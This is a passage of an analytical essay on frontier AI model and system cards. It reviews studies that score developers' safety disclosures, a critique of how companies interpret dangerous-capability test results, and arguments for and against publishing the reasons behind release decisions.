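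Developers could make this kind of counting unnecessary by reporting how they use test results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting tests that includes an entry for which decisions a result informs and which outcomes would trigger an action, such as not releasing the model.

### What outside studies measure

Most outside studies of cards measure how much they disclose about the model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the public documentation of 50 models on a 100-point scale. Software searched the web for each item, and three language models voted on whether the documents covered it in detail, in passing or not at all. The exercise cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most developers scored below 60%.

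The text of the Atlas mentions 23 items, but its table lists 36. None covers why the developer released the model, so a developer could get full marks without giving a reason. The closest items are the release date, worth half a point, and the forms in which the developer distributes the model, worth two points. The Atlas also reports 947 different section names across documentation for five frontier models and 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Usage information alone appeared under 97 names, so page counts based on headings may be unreliable.

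Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure about their models and company practices. The mean score was 41, down 17 points from 2024, though the researchers had made several indicators more demanding. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. According to the index, the whole industry is most opaque about training data, computing power, how people use the models and the models' effects on society.

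xAI therefore came near the top of one ranking and joint last in the other. Both results may be fair, because the Atlas gives 45 of its 100 points to risks and safety tests, while the index covers much more about data and business practice. Neither score would tell a reader whether xAI had explained its decision to release Grok 4.

Free Systems' *Model Cards* (2026), a lighter comparison, turns developers' reports into 28 trading cards. It covers nine developers up to September 2026, and 16 of the trading cards are for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have separate trading cards, although Anthropic published one system card for both. The trading card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives test scores, a summary of the model's abilities and the length of its system card, 28,000 words. Free Systems invites readers to look for gaps in safety reporting, but *Model Cards* too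 compares what developers disclose about their models.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests that comes closer to covering the release decision. Most of its criteria concern how the developer ran a test, such as who graded the answers. The last group covers how the developer interpreted the results, including how long staff had to do so before deployment, what evidence would have changed the conclusion, and any notable disagreements. The criterion on time would have required OpenAI to disclose how rushed the GPT-4o tests were.

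Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could object before the results were final. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports. No report met the other seven, which included stating concretely what results would have changed the conclusion. No test in the Opus 4 card met more than 11 criteria, even partly.

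A missing detail can change what a result seems to show. OpenAI used an easier, single-answer version of a virology test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's maker, SecureBio, ran its harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that readers of the o3 card would not have seen.

The study mainly measures disclosure about tests, with a few criteria on the decision. It also leaves out human trials and red teaming, which STREAM doesn't yet cover. The three evaluations that Anthropic tied to a safety level in the Opus 4 card were all of these kinds, so the study scored that card on the tests from which Anthropic drew fewer conclusions.

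Samadi (2026), *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, is the only one of these studies mainly about the release decision, and it is the least numerical. Samadi read eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether an outsider could follow the reasoning from a test result to a threshold, a safeguard, the remaining risk and the decision. Samadi praised the Claude 4 card and Meta's report on Muse Spark. In the Muse Spark report, Meta wrote that the model had probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and that the safeguards had made the remaining risk acceptable for use in its Meta AI product.

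Samadi later published a scoring method, *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (2026), with eight weighted categories. Of its 100 points, 12 are for identifying who judged the evidence and who could challenge the conclusion, 12 for the decision rule, and 12 for what would prompt a revision. Nobody seems to have used the method on a large set of cards. Samadi's judgements are also less reliable than those of Reed and colleagues because they come from a single reader.

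### Stein-Perlman's argument

In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman made the harsher criticism that companies publish scores and conclude that their models are safe enough, but usually don't explain how the scores support that conclusion. For o3, OpenAI reported four biology tests. The model did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the rest, yet OpenAI concluded that it was only "on the cusp" of the dangerous level. Google reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the scores with human performance. Reed and colleagues later made the comparison and found that the model beat experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

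Stein-Perlman also argued that the scores were too low because the companies tested their models badly. One version of Claude scored 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks when Anthropic tested it, but METR had got 0.51 from the same version. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman acknowledged picking such examples selectively, because the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison.

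None of the three companies seems to have published a detailed answer. The best defence of them comes from Reed and colleagues, who were not replying to Stein-Perlman. They thought developers might have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together rather than follow fixed rules, because the science is young and nobody is sure how much each test should count. But they still wanted developers to publish in advance which results would suggest a higher risk, even if these thresholds weren't binding. OpenAI already had such "indicative thresholds" internally.

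The second count partly supports Stein-Perlman, since Anthropic drew a conclusion about safeguards from only three of its ten biology tests. Samadi thought much better of the same card, but was praising the decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4, while Stein-Perlman was criticizing the decision to leave them off Sonnet 4, a decision Anthropic explained less well. AI Lab Watch asks companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which Stein-Perlman said "should be easy."

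### Arguments for publishing the reasons

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) bases its case on accountability. A hospital that uses an AI system has to answer to its patients, and a bank has to answer to its regulator. Neither can defend its choice if nobody can show who checked the system, who could have refused and who is responsible for the outcome. On this argument, the developer that answers those questions will make sales first, because its customers can defend buying from it. The paper concedes that this works only if buyers, insurers and owners ask those questions, and that otherwise the first developer to keep good records pays for them without any return.

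The evidence on whether buyers do ask is mixed. In Stanford CRFM's index, companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest, which fits the argument. But among the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between how often people downloaded a model and how thoroughly its card covered safety and governance. People who download a free model may care less about that coverage than a business customer such as a bank does. Neither study measured whether anyone had explained a release.

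A second argument is that people learn more from a mistake when the reasoning behind it is written down. McCaslin and colleagues compare AI testing with medicine, where shared reporting standards help researchers check and build on each other's work. For example, when other researchers repeated Meta's hacking tests with a better set-up, the model's score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. According to Stein-Perlman, the model still wasn't dangerous, so Meta had reached the right conclusion for a bad reason. If Meta had published only the conclusion, readers would have had less reason to doubt how it was reached.

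The third argument is that outsiders can hold a company to reasons it has published. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI promised in its 2025 framework to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision", so readers can now fault a card that lacks it. Samadi noted that the promise allows redactions and covers only "major" deployments, a term OpenAI largely interprets for itself. After Anthropic abandoned its promise to define ASL-4, Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic replied that it had a defined process, in which the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them. The public still doesn't see the board's reasons under that process.

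*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) discusses how to make developers' criteria for acceptable risk comparable. It also treats justifying deployment decisions as a separate task, which includes both documenting and validating the reasoning.

### Arguments against

Legal liability is probably the objection that matters most to companies, though few people raise it in public. *AI Model Facts*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, comes closest when it complains that some proposed rules on disclosing training data seem "focused on influencing the outcome of pending litigation". The same worry applies to release decisions, because plaintiffs would use a sentence such as "we launched although two of our testers advised us to wait" as evidence against the company. However, American courts can often make companies hand over internal documents, and Mira Murati's testimony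 about GPT-4 Turbo became public through a lawsuit. Leaving such details out of a card mostly delays their disclosure, and a company that had good reasons for its decision loses the chance to give them first.

Security is the least controversial objection to fuller reports. McCaslin and colleagues, who want much fuller reports, accept that details of weapons tests could help an attacker, and Samadi accepts redactions for the same reason. But this objection applies mainly to the evidence, since it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that a company had considered a two-month delay.

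Mamirov and colleagues describe the commercial objection that detailed documentation can reveal a developer's training methods, data or designs to competitors. Writing the documentation also takes staff time. The commercial objection covers more of the release decision than the security objection does, because timing and cost are often reasons for a release and are commercially sensitive. Anthropic's leaked draft about Mythos, for example, said the model was very expensive to run. A company could admit that cost was one of its reasons without publishing the figure.

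Nobody prominent seems to have argued in print that publishing dissent would make AI company staff less candid, but the problem is familiar in large organizations. People who expect strangers to read their memos write more cautiously or raise their objections by phone. Senior officials disagreed bluntly in the FDA's file on eteplirsen, which suggests that publication doesn't always have this effect. But they were public servants with a legal duty to give reasons, and an employee with company shares and no such duty may be more cautious. Some companies may have little formal dissent to protect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Amazon 10% on having designated people who can advise and challenge management about risk.

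The hardest objection to answer is that companies would write their reasons afterwards to fit the decision. The Opus 4 card shows the risk, since Anthropic had planned the ASL-3 safeguards before it had the results it gave as the reason for them. Longer cards wouldn't fix this, and Samadi warns that a very comprehensive report can make readers confident before they have understood its limits. Reed and colleagues propose that, before running the tests, companies publish the important results to watch for. A company could still ignore its own list, but everyone would be able to see that it had.

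### Records with fewer readers

There are several options between full publication and silence. The simplest is a redacted report in which the company explains what it removed and why. Samadi's method gives partial credit for this, and Anthropic does some of it in its risk reports. Redaction works well for a dangerous test result but badly for a disagreement among staff, because readers learn only that somebody objected.

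McCaslin and colleagues prefer attestation, in which the developer gives the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues counted a withheld item as reported if a third party had vouched for it. Anthropic already gives its full weapons assessment to outside partners, so it could ask one of them to state publicly whether the withheld results support its conclusion.

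Companies can also show the whole record to a regulator or an auditor, as they must for the EU's Model Report and could do for the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. This addresses most of the concerns about security, trade secrets and candour. It helps less with liability, since the regulator may also bring the case. It also keeps the company's reasons from the public, who then can't hold the company to them.

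The designs can be combined. A company could publish a page with the decision, the people who made it, the alternatives and the conditions for reversing it, and keep the test details and internal objections in a file that only an auditor sees. The auditor would then state whether the page matched the file. This would help with reasons written after the fact only if the auditor received the file before the launch, with dates on the documents. The attestations that Reed and colleagues recommend for withheld test details cover only whether the developer followed best practice in testing the model.
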